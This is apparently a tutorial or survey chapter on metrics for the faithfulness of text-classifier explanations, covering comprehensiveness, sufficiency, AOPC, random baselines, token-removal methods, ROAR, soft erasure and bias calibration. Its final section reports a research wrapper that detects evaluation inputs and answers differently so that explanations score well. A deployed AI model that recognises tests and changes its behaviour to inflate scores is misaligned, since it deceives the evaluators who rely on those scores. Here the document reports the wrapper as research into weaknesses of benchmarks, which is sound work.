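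With a two-word rationale from a ten-word text, the comprehensiveness test leaves the classifier eight words, but the sufficiency test leaves it only two. Sufficiency therefore depends much more on how the classifier handles fragments.

Researchers evaluate explanations of image classifiers with a similar pair of tests, which Sarpong and Commey describe as deletion and insertion curves. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes features from the most to the least important and plots the classifier's output. For an insertion curve, the evaluator starts from an empty or blurred input and adds features in the same order. At each rationale size, comprehensiveness is how far the deletion curve has fallen from the original probability, and sufficiency is how far the insertion curve remains below it.

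### Choosing the length of the rationale

As with token F1, the evaluator must choose the number of top-ranked tokens, k, that form the rationale. If k is fixed at the average length of the human rationales, the score measures how much the prediction changes when the evaluator removes as many tokens as people typically highlight. This approach takes little compute because each text needs only three runs of the classifier.

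With a fixed k, the rationale makes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Removing five tokens takes away half of a ten-token text but a twentieth of a hundred-token one. If a text has five tokens or fewer, the rationale is the whole text, so the scores don't depend on how the tokens are ranked.

The alternative is to remove increasing shares of the text and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and call the average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comprehensiveness their formula is

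AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ (m(x)_j − m(x \ r_b)_j), summed from b = 0 to |B|

where |B| is the number of bins (here five) and r_b contains the top-ranked tokens up to bin b. Suppose the probability falls as follows:

| Top-ranked tokens removed | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The drops add up to 1.75. The formula divides this by six, because it also counts the starting point before any tokens are removed, and gives 0.29. A plain mean over the five bins gives 0.35. The first result is always five-sixths of the second, so the choice of divisor cannot change which of two methods scores higher if both use the same code. However, it can easily mislead someone comparing numbers from two publications.

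The starting point is harder to interpret for sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues say only that the definition is analogous, but keeping 0% of the tokens leaves an empty text, for which the fall in probability is usually not zero. Suppose the falls in the five bins are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the fall on an empty text is 0.40. The mean of the five bins is 0.21. Dividing the total by six instead gives 0.18 if the code counts the starting point as zero, and 0.24 if it runs the classifier on the empty text and includes that fall.

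AOPC averages over unevenly spaced bins, so it is not really an area, despite its name. Joining the points in the table with straight lines and measuring the area up to 50% gives an average fall of 0.46. AOPC is lower because three of its five bins lie within the top 10% of tokens. This emphasis suits someone who wants short explanations, but the order of the bottom half of the tokens doesn't affect either score.

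The smallest bins also cause problems in short texts. One per cent of the ten-word review is a tenth of a word, so the result depends on how the code rounds. Suppose removing the top word lowers the probability by 0.30, the top two by 0.55 and the top five by 0.60. If the code rounds up, the first three bins all remove just the top word, and the plain mean is 0.41. If it rounds down, the first two bins remove nothing, and the mean is 0.29. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, which average 16 tokens, have the same problem. The film reviews in ERASER are longer, and 1% of the average review is about eight tokens.

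### Why the scores need a random baseline

A rationale that covers the whole text scores well on both metrics without explaining anything. Keeping it leaves the text unchanged, so its sufficiency is 0. Removing it leaves an empty text, so its comprehensiveness is the original probability minus the probability the classifier gives on an empty text. A shorter rationale can score even higher on comprehensiveness if removing it leaves words that count against the prediction, as when removing "wonderful" and "funny" leaves "dull". Still, longer rationales generally have an advantage on both metrics, so a comparison is fair only if the methods select the same number of tokens.

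If a hate speech classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.85 for an empty text, removing tokens from a normal post will rarely lower that probability by much, so even a perfect explanation would have low comprehensiveness for that class. Separate scores for each predicted class would show whether this has happened.

Removing tokens can also lower the classifier's confidence just because the text becomes shorter and stranger. To estimate this effect, DeYoung and colleagues gave the tokens random scores, computed both metrics from the resulting order, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows these baselines and each classifier's task score (accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets).

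| Dataset | Classifier's task score | Random comprehensiveness | Random sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The same score can be good on one dataset and bad on another. A sufficiency of 0.12 is no better than chance on FEVER, but it would be far better than chance on e-SNLI and worse than chance on BoolQ. The near-zero baselines for BoolQ and Evidence Inference come from two weak classifiers applied to very long texts. Their probabilities hardly changed even when they were given only a random selection of tokens, so a low sufficiency on these datasets is not evidence of a good explanation.

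Random rationales should be as long as the rationales they are compared with, which takes some care when methods highlight different kinds of units. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Removing the most important item would take out one token in the first case, two in the second and often more in the third. The framework therefore removes as many distinct tokens for every method as the phrase pairs contain. Its random baseline removes the average number across the dataset.

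When the amount of text was equalised, single tokens and phrase pairs always beat the random baseline on comprehensiveness. Token pairs mostly fell below it when the scores came from Integrated Gradients. On FEVER, both kinds of pairs also did not reliably beat it on sufficiency. Without the baseline, readers would have seen that these methods scored lower than the others, but not that they did no better than chance. Matching the number of tokens in each text would be stricter than matching the average, since removing a given number of tokens affects a short text more.

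### Different calculations under the same names

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, treats a lower sufficiency as better, as DeYoung and colleagues do, and lists metrics based on changed predictions under names of their own. Other publications use "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for different calculations. The example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 shows how much the scores can differ:

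| Convention | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.55 (higher is better) | 0.10 (lower is better) |
| Reversed signs | −0.55 (lower is better) | −0.10 (higher is better) |
| Fall divided by the original probability | 0.61 (higher is better) | 0.11 (lower is better) |
| Changed and unchanged predictions | 1 (higher is better) | 1 (higher is better) |
| Swapped names | 0.10 (lower is better) | 0.55 (higher is better) |

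Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both change sign if they are calculated as the new probability minus the original. A fall in probability then gives a negative score, so low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency indicate a faithful explanation. A reader who assumed the usual direction would rank the explanation methods backwards.

Some definitions clip negative differences to zero before averaging, so differences of 0.20 and −0.20 average 0.10 instead of 0. This also raises the random baseline, because random removal often produces small changes in both directions and clipping keeps only the positive ones. An evaluator who clips a method's scores therefore has to clip the baseline's scores too.

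*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides both differences by the original probability, m(x)_j, and reports the results as percentages. One of its classifiers has a comprehensiveness of 68.21 on Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to a bank. The classifier therefore lost an average of 68% of its original probability, which is not the same as a fall of 0.68. The two calculations differ most on uncertain predictions. For example, a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 is 0.25 as a difference and 0.50 after division.

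**Changed predictions.** *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* gives a text a comprehensiveness of 1 if removing the rationale changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. Its sufficiency is 1 if the rationale alone preserves the predicted class, so higher sufficiency is better. It then averages the scores over rationales of every possible length. These scores are easy to interpret but ignore how much the class probability changes. In a two-class task, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 gives a comprehensiveness of 0, while a smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.49 gives 1.

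Both meanings can occur in one document. The introduction to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes comprehensiveness as a loss of confidence, while a later chapter reprints the framework and its counts of changed predictions.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) gives the standard formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency but swaps the two definitions in its prose, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing the context around it. The same passage refers to the probability of the correct label, although DeYoung and colleagues, whose work it follows, use the predicted class. The formulas are probably more reliable than the prose, but only the code could show what was computed.

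A published random baseline can help detect whether the two metrics' names have been swapped or their signs reversed. Deleting a few random tokens usually lowers a classifier's confidence in its prediction only slightly, while keeping only those tokens lowers it much more. On five of the seven ERASER datasets, the sufficiency score for random tokens was roughly three to six times the comprehensiveness score. If a paper reports the opposite pattern for short rationales, its definitions are worth checking.

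Readers can correct reversed signs and swapped names once they notice them. If a paper reports only averages of clipped or divided scores, or counts of changed predictions, readers would need the probabilities for each text to calculate the drops in probability.

### Language models that classify by prompt

A large language model can classify a text without special training if the prompt contains the text and a question, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same, but the evaluator must decide what counts as the class probability and which parts of the prompt can be removed.

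The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary rather than one to each class. The vocabulary has between 32,000 and about 152,000 entries in the models discussed below. The evaluator can use the probabilities of the label words directly or rescale them so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.54 to "positive", 0.06 to "negative", and the rest to other tokens. After the evaluator deletes the rationale, the two labels get 0.14 and 0.26. The direct probability of "positive" falls by 0.40, while the rescaled probability falls by 0.55, from 0.90 to 0.35. The direct version mixes two effects, a shift from one label to the other and a shift away from both labels.

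Labels with several tokens create another difficulty because the probability of the whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities and can become extremely small. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses a language model to produce attribution scores and addresses this problem by replacing each probability p with −1/log p. This keeps the order of the probabilities but makes tiny values easier to tell apart. A comprehensiveness score computed from these values would no longer be a fall in probability, so it would belong in the table of variants above.

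Some commercial models return text without probabilities. An evaluator can then count changed predictions, or run the same prompt many times and estimate the original class's probability from the share of answers that name it. With 20 runs, that share can only change in steps of 0.05.

The instruction words are a less obvious problem. If they are removable, a method can raise its comprehensiveness by highlighting the question. Removing the question may make the model less confident because the prompt no longer states the task, which reveals nothing about the evidence in the review. In the sufficiency test, too, the model may have to answer a question that is no longer in the prompt. For its attribution scores, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* masks only words of the input text and always keeps the instructions and the list of labels. This is the better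 choice for explaining why a text received its label. Making the whole prompt removable addresses the broader question of which parts of the prompt the output depends on.

### An example: removing attention layers

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, June 2026) used the two metrics to study pruning, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by removing parts of it. Tropeano and colleagues removed whole attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. Earlier work had found that removing up to a third of these layers can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. The paper tested whether explanations remain as faithful after pruning.

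They tested five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two versions of Qwen-3. The eight datasets covered multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions, sentiment and inference between sentences. For each model, they ranked the attention layers by how much each changed its input, and removed up to 16 layers one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least.

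At each step they explained the model's answers with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that samples subsets of words. They used 200 random texts per dataset and three random seeds. If they ran every combination, they produced 816,000 explanations. The experiments took more than 6,000 GPU hours. They computed AOPC over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in ERASER.

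Tropeano and colleagues scored the tokens of the task prompt along with those of the text. In their prompt for SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the question and the cue for an answer add eight words to the sentence. For a ten-word sentence, 44% of the removable words would belong to the question and cue. Some of the measured changes may reflect how a pruned model responds to a question with missing words rather than how it uses the evidence.

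The clearest separation between accuracy and faithfulness scores occurred with Llama-3 on BoolQ. These are the results with LIME:

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

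Removing one layer left accuracy almost unchanged, but comprehensiveness fell by more than three-quarters and sufficiency became much worse. Removing three more layers brought both scores close to their original values. The four-layer removal includes the first layer, so losing that layer cannot be enough to make explanations unfaithful. The single-layer result may come from poor LIME scores for that version of the model, or from the model responding unusually to incomplete prompts. The two metrics cannot distinguish these causes. Testing only one of the two pruned models would have given a misleading picture of how pruning affects explanations.

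Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2 was 0.491 at every level of pruning shown in the main results, which suggests that it gave nearly every sentence the same label. Comprehensiveness still ranged from −0.012 with 12 layers removed to 0.246 with 16. The higher score shows that the highlighted tokens affected the model's confidence, but it is not evidence that the model could tell positive sentences from negative ones.

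Tropeano and colleagues judge that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. This held in all 30 combinations with multiple-choice questions, but in only 8 of the 16 with Llama-3.

The judgment is based more on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency. Sufficiency also tended to fall, which alone would suggest more faithful explanations. Tropeano and colleagues point out that pruning can lower a model's average confidence, which tends to lower both scores. If the original probability in the film review example were 0.60 instead of 0.90, and the probability without the rationale were still 0.35, comprehensiveness would be 0.25 instead of 0.55. Lower confidence may therefore explain part of the apparent loss of faithfulness.

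The scores were also less stable on datasets whose labels have only one or two tokens. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that averaging over the tokens of a longer label smooths out noise. This is plausible, but the long labels all belong to multiple-choice questions and the short ones to other tasks, so the type of task could also explain the difference.

Finally, they compared the explanations with human highlights. Four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset, including three that all four marked. The explanations' agreement with these highlights declined only slightly as the models lost layers, even where comprehensiveness changed sharply. The sample was small and the annotators often disagreed, but someone measuring only token F1 or AUPRC would have missed most of the change in the faithfulness scores.

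## Choosing how to remove tokens

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on what, if anything, replaces the removed words. Deleting "wonderful" and "funny" from the film review leaves "A dull script, but the acting is and", which is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data. The classifier's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone, because the sentence is strange, or for both reasons, and comprehensiveness measures only the total fall.

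Unfamiliar inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify photographs with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such images. Neighbouring pixels are far more redundant than the words of a short review, so the effect on text is probably smaller.

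Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this objection needs a better argument. If the evaluator is studying one fixed classifier, its confidence clearly fell because the evaluator removed some words. How it would have responded if such texts had been familiar is a question about a different classifier.

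Their own argument starts from the premise that people expect an explanation to tell them how the classifier learned to use words as evidence. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then tests it by replacing the word with a placeholder. Every comprehensiveness score then depends on the classifier's output for the placeholder, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from the network's random starting values and other accidents of training. Random starting values also affect the classifier's output for ordinary texts, but less, because the training data limit their influence.

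### The main options

The simplest method is to delete the words and close the gaps. This works with any classifier, including a commercial one that accepts only text. However, deletion shifts the position of every later word and can change the meaning of the sentence. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a normal sentence that praises the film.

A mask token is a placeholder that replaces a removed word, so the other words keep their positions and the input shows where a word is missing. BERT and similar models are first trained to predict hidden words from text with many mask tokens. Their later training as classifiers usually includes none, and many newer language models have no mask token. Replacing the word's input vector with zeros also keeps the positions, but the zero vector matches no real token.

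Blocking attention leaves a word in the input but prevents the classifier from using it. The evaluator sets every attention weight on that word to zero and rescales the other weights so that they again add up to 1. This requires no placeholder, and the remaining words keep their positions. It does require some access to the model's internals, so it rarely works with commercial models.

Averaging over likely replacements produces the most natural texts. A language model fills the gaps in several ways, the classifier scores each completed text, and the evaluator averages the outputs, giving more weight to likelier completions. But the replacements can restore the evidence that was removed. In "A dull script, but the acting is … and …", the word "but" makes praise likely, so many completions will resemble "great and lively". The probability of "positive" then stays high, and comprehensiveness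 is close to 0 even if the classifier relied heavily on the removed words, "wonderful" and "funny". Averaging measures how much the words add to what the context already suggests, rather than whether the classifier used them.

### Which option disturbs the classifier least

Hase and colleagues compared all five methods by using each to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measuring how far accuracy fell. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI (the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based). Because they chose the tokens at random, they attributed differences in accuracy to the method of removal.

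Using the mask token and blocking attention worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points with BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points with RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention with RoBERTa. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

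The comparison may be unfair to averaging. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, the researchers removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction, except with averaging, where they used only one set because that method was over ten times slower. A majority vote over ten predictions is likely to be more accurate than a single prediction, so the voting could explain some of the gap.

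Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how strange the altered text is to the classifier. A mask token shows where words were removed and deletion doesn't, so a classifier may be more accurate with mask tokens partly because it has more information. Still, the results favour mask tokens or blocked attention for an evaluator who cannot retrain the classifier. Running both and comparing the resulting rankings of explanation methods would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

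### Training the classifier on masked texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to make incomplete texts familiar to the classifier by training it on them. For every training text, they added a copy that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and the original label. If the classifier learns this task well, the probability it gives each label for a fragment approaches that label's share of the texts containing the fragment. A fall in confidence when tokens are removed can then be interpreted as a loss of information about the label.

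This training improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly removed the differences between deletion, mask tokens, zero vectors and blocked attention. (Averaging was too slow to include.) On complete texts, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference.

The faithfulness scores changed much more. These are the results for BERT classifiers explained with LIME, with tokens removed by blocking attention:

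| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked training | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs had made the scores easier to raise. This is probably part of the reason, but the two columns describe different classifiers. A classifier trained on inputs that often have words missing may learn to rely on more of the words, so removing the top few would actually matter less. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

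Masked training can also change which explanation method scores better. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for words that almost guarantee the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20; lower is better) but worse sufficiency with masked training (0.31 against 0.27).

Better evidence that ordinary classifiers respond oddly to fragments comes from random search, which tries about a thousand random sets of tokens for each text and keeps the one with the best score. On SNLI, it reached a sufficiency of −0.02 with ordinary classifiers, meaning they were slightly more confident on the selected fragments than on the whole text. With masked training, the same search scored worse, at 0.15. An ordinary classifier apparently becomes very confident on some fragment of almost any text, whether or not that fragment explains its decision.

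Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, using the same amount of compute. Hase and colleagues developed a more efficient search that did even better, and they recommend it for classifiers trained on masked inputs. For ordinary classifiers, a search may mostly find fragments that score well by accident.

The training copies still differ from the test inputs in two ways. They lose random words, while an evaluator removes the words an explanation method has chosen, such as all the adjectives. They also keep at most half of the text, while most comprehensiveness tests keep 80% to 95%. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that chance details of training may still affect the scores. The method is useful only to someone willing to deploy the classifier trained with masking, because the scores do not describe the one trained normally.

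### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different form of retraining, called ROAR (remove and retrain). To apply it to text, an evaluator would:

1. compute attribution scores for every training and test text
2. remove the top-ranked tokens, for example the top 10%, from all of them
3. train a new classifier from scratch on the shortened training texts
4. measure its accuracy on the shortened test texts
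5. repeat this for other percentages, for several random seeds, and for random attribution scores.

A good attribution method should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. On three image datasets, the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates were the only ones that clearly did better. The experiments required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, so ROAR requires a great deal of computation.

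The main objection to ROAR is that the new classifier is not the one the evaluator wanted to explain. For example, the newsgroup classifier described earlier relied on "Posting", a word unrelated to religion. If an explanation method correctly highlighted "Posting" and the evaluator removed it from every message, a new classifier could learn to use other words and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a poor score.

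Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. If it does not fall, either the inputs were useless or other inputs contain the same information, and removing more inputs should eventually produce a sharp drop. This argument supports using ROAR to test whether a method finds informative words, but not to test which of several informative words the classifier used, as in the case of "Posting".

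Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has the same weakness. They created examples with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst order, starting with the 12 supposedly useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, which they take as the correct result.

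But the formula that generated the data gives all 16 features a shared source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 "useless" features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on those 12 features, and the early fall in accuracy reflected this. Retraining hid the dependence because the new model found another way to cancel the noise. ROAR's ranking was correct as a measure of how much information the features carry about the label, but not of how much the original model used them.

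ROAR cannot score an individual explanation, because it needs explanations for the whole dataset. Its scores may also depend on properties of the explanations unrelated to accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions for images, which has no obvious equivalent for text.

### Erasing part of each token

All the methods so far treat a token as either present or absent. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead erase part of each token's input vector, in proportion to its attribution score. This removes the need to choose a rationale length and distinguishes two attribution methods that pick the same top tokens but give them different scores.

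Let x_i be the input vector of token i and a_i its attribution score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The perturbed vector is

x′_i = x_i ⊙ e_i

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and e_i is a random vector of zeros and ones. Each entry of e_i is 1 with probability a_i in the sufficiency test and 1 − a_i in the comprehensiveness test. If "wonderful" has a score of 0.8 and its vector has 768 entries, the sufficiency test keeps about 614 of them, and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 154.

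The scores compare the resulting fall in confidence with the fall on an input made up entirely of zeros:

D(x′) = max(0, m(x)_j − m(x′)_j)

soft comprehensiveness = D(x′ with important parts erased) / D(all zeros)

soft sufficiency = D(x′ with important parts kept) / D(all zeros)

Lower soft sufficiency is better here, as with ordinary sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras report 1 minus this value, so higher is better in their results.

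A small denominator can inflate the score. If a hate speech classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.90 for a post and 0.85 for an all-zero input, the denominator is the difference, 0.05. A fall of 0.10 in the probability then gives a soft comprehensiveness of 2. Posts in the class that the classifier chooses by default can therefore dominate an average.

To compare the soft and ordinary metrics, Zhao and Aletras measured how often a real attribution method's scores did better than random scores on each metric, using four datasets and five attribution methods. For comprehensiveness, the share was 0.529 with the soft version and 0.394 with the ordinary one. For sufficiency, it was 0.462 with the soft version and 0.349 with the ordinary one.

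Both versions have disappointing results, since tossing a coin would give 0.5. Ties may explain some of the difference between them. The test counts a tie as a failure, and the ordinary metrics in this comparison set all negative differences to zero, which makes ties more likely. Random erasure breaks ties, which would move a share of 0.39 towards 0.5 even if the soft metric were no better at recognising faithful explanations.

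It is also unclear whether soft erasure avoids strange inputs. Networks such as BERT are trained with dropout, which randomly erases a few entries of a vector, but this doesn't prepare them for vectors with 80% of their entries missing, which don't correspond to any word.

### Holding the amount of erased text equal

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identified another flaw in the soft metrics. A method whose scores are larger on average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and erases more of it in the comprehensiveness test, which usually improves its results on both. For example, doubling a set of scores that lie between 0 and 0.5 would probably improve both results without changing the order of the tokens.

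Huang and Chan measured this with the language model Llama on film reviews, using a later version of the soft metrics that erases whole tokens at random and compares the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. These are some of the results, with sufficiency converted so that lower is better:

| Attribution method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
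|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.868 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.862 | 0.013 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.913 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.911 | 0.005 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.968 | 0.004 |

Random scores had better sufficiency than every method except Grad-ELLM, which also kept far more words than the others. The evidence for comprehensiveness is weaker because random scores had no advantage over DeepLIFT, even though they were four times as large on average.

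Attention weights need particular care for this reason. Muscato and colleagues report both soft and ordinary scores for hate speech classifiers, and base the erasure on attention. Attention weights normally add up to 1 over the whole text, so unless the evaluator rescales them, the soft sufficiency test keeps the equivalent of one token, however long the post is.

Huang and Chan's solution is to fix the expected share of retained text, π, in advance. They raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average of the new scores equals π:

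(1/n) × Σ a_i^α = π

Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.4. Another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, with an average of 0.22. For π = 0.4, the first method needs α = 1 and the second needs α = 0.5, which makes their scores identical. An evaluator repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

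This equalizes the amount of retained text, but the scale of the scores still matters. If the second method had halved the first method's scores, the correction would produce about 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. These are flatter than the originals, even though both methods give the tokens the same relative importance. Scores of zero also stay at zero for any positive α, so a method that gives half of the tokens a score of zero can never reach a π above 0.5.

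With the correction, random scores fell from near the top to last place in average sufficiency on both language models that Huang and Chan tested. The comprehensiveness results were still less convincing, because random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead depended on a single dataset. On that model, it scored 2.40 on BoolQ, while no method exceeded 0.82 on the other four datasets. Value Zeroing, plain attention and DeepLIFT would all have higher averages than Grad-ELLM if BoolQ were excluded. This is another case of the denominator problem, and reporting each dataset separately avoids it.

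Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need that much context for the task or the methods rank the top tokens incorrectly. They also note that their correction makes comparisons fairer but does not make the erased inputs more natural.

### Correcting the classifier's response to gaps

When words are removed, classifiers may drift towards one particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this drift, known as missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out tumour-free parts of the image.

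They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts missing. If p_c is the share of complete inputs that it assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of incomplete ones, the bias is

Σ q_c × log(q_c / p_c)

summed over the classes. The result is 0 if the shares are the same. For two classes and natural logarithms, a shift from an even split to 80/20 gives 0.19, and a shift to 57/43 gives about 0.01.

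Their method, MCal, corrects the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. It replaces the raw class scores z, before they are converted to probabilities, with Wz + b. The matrix W and vector b contain only six numbers in total for a two-class task. Sridhar and colleagues choose these numbers so that the corrected prediction on an incomplete input matches the classifier's original prediction on the complete one as often as possible. The optimisation problem is convex, so the usual training methods cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Because the bias grows with the amount of missing text, they fit a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10% or 20%.

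They tested MCal on medical images, tables of patient data and two sets of medical multiple-choice questions. These are the remaining biases for Llama on the questions:

| Approach | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Blocking attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Further training on incomplete texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
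| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Deletion made the bias worse on one dataset, and blocking attention helped much more on MedQA than on MedMCQA, which is another reason to be cautious about ranking removal methods in general. MCal also did far better than further training, which is surprising because training can change the whole network. MCal probably did better because it uses a separate correction for each removal rate. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single correction for all rates, it typically did worse than further training.

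Individual predictions can be wrong even when the bias is low, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The measure also assumes that removing random words should not change the share of predictions in each class, which is doubtful for some tasks. If a hateful post loses its only slur, "normal" may be the correct label for what remains. A hate speech classifier that predicts "normal" more often as words are removed may therefore be responding correctly, and a correction that restores the original shares would hide this.

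The evidence that MCal improves explanations is limited. After the correction, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency on the brain scans but lower comprehensiveness. Sridhar and colleagues interpret the lower comprehensiveness as a sign that the classifier had become more robust, although it is usually taken to mean that the explanations are worse. Both changes would be expected from a correction designed to preserve the original prediction when parts of the input are missing.

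MCal takes much less compute than retraining, but it needs the classifier's raw scores, which some commercial models do not provide. The resulting faithfulness scores apply to the classifier with MCal's correction, so an evaluator should either state this when reporting them or deploy the corrected classifier.

### A classifier that recognises the test

Strange inputs are a more serious problem when someone wants a high score, because they can reveal that a classifier is being tested. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper that makes a classifier answer differently during evaluation. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

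The wrapper contains a second network, the detector, which sorts inputs for a two-class task into five types: a complete text, a rationale for either class, or a text with the rationale for either class removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier. It gives "positive" a probability of 1 if the detector detects a rationale for "positive", and 0 if it detects a text with that rationale removed.

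For the ten-word film review, with an original probability of 0.90, a perfect wrapper would score 0.90 on comprehensiveness and −0.10 on sufficiency, the best scores any classifier could get with that original probability.

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on ERASER's film reviews, using the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. Sufficiency is converted so that lower is better:

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
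|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

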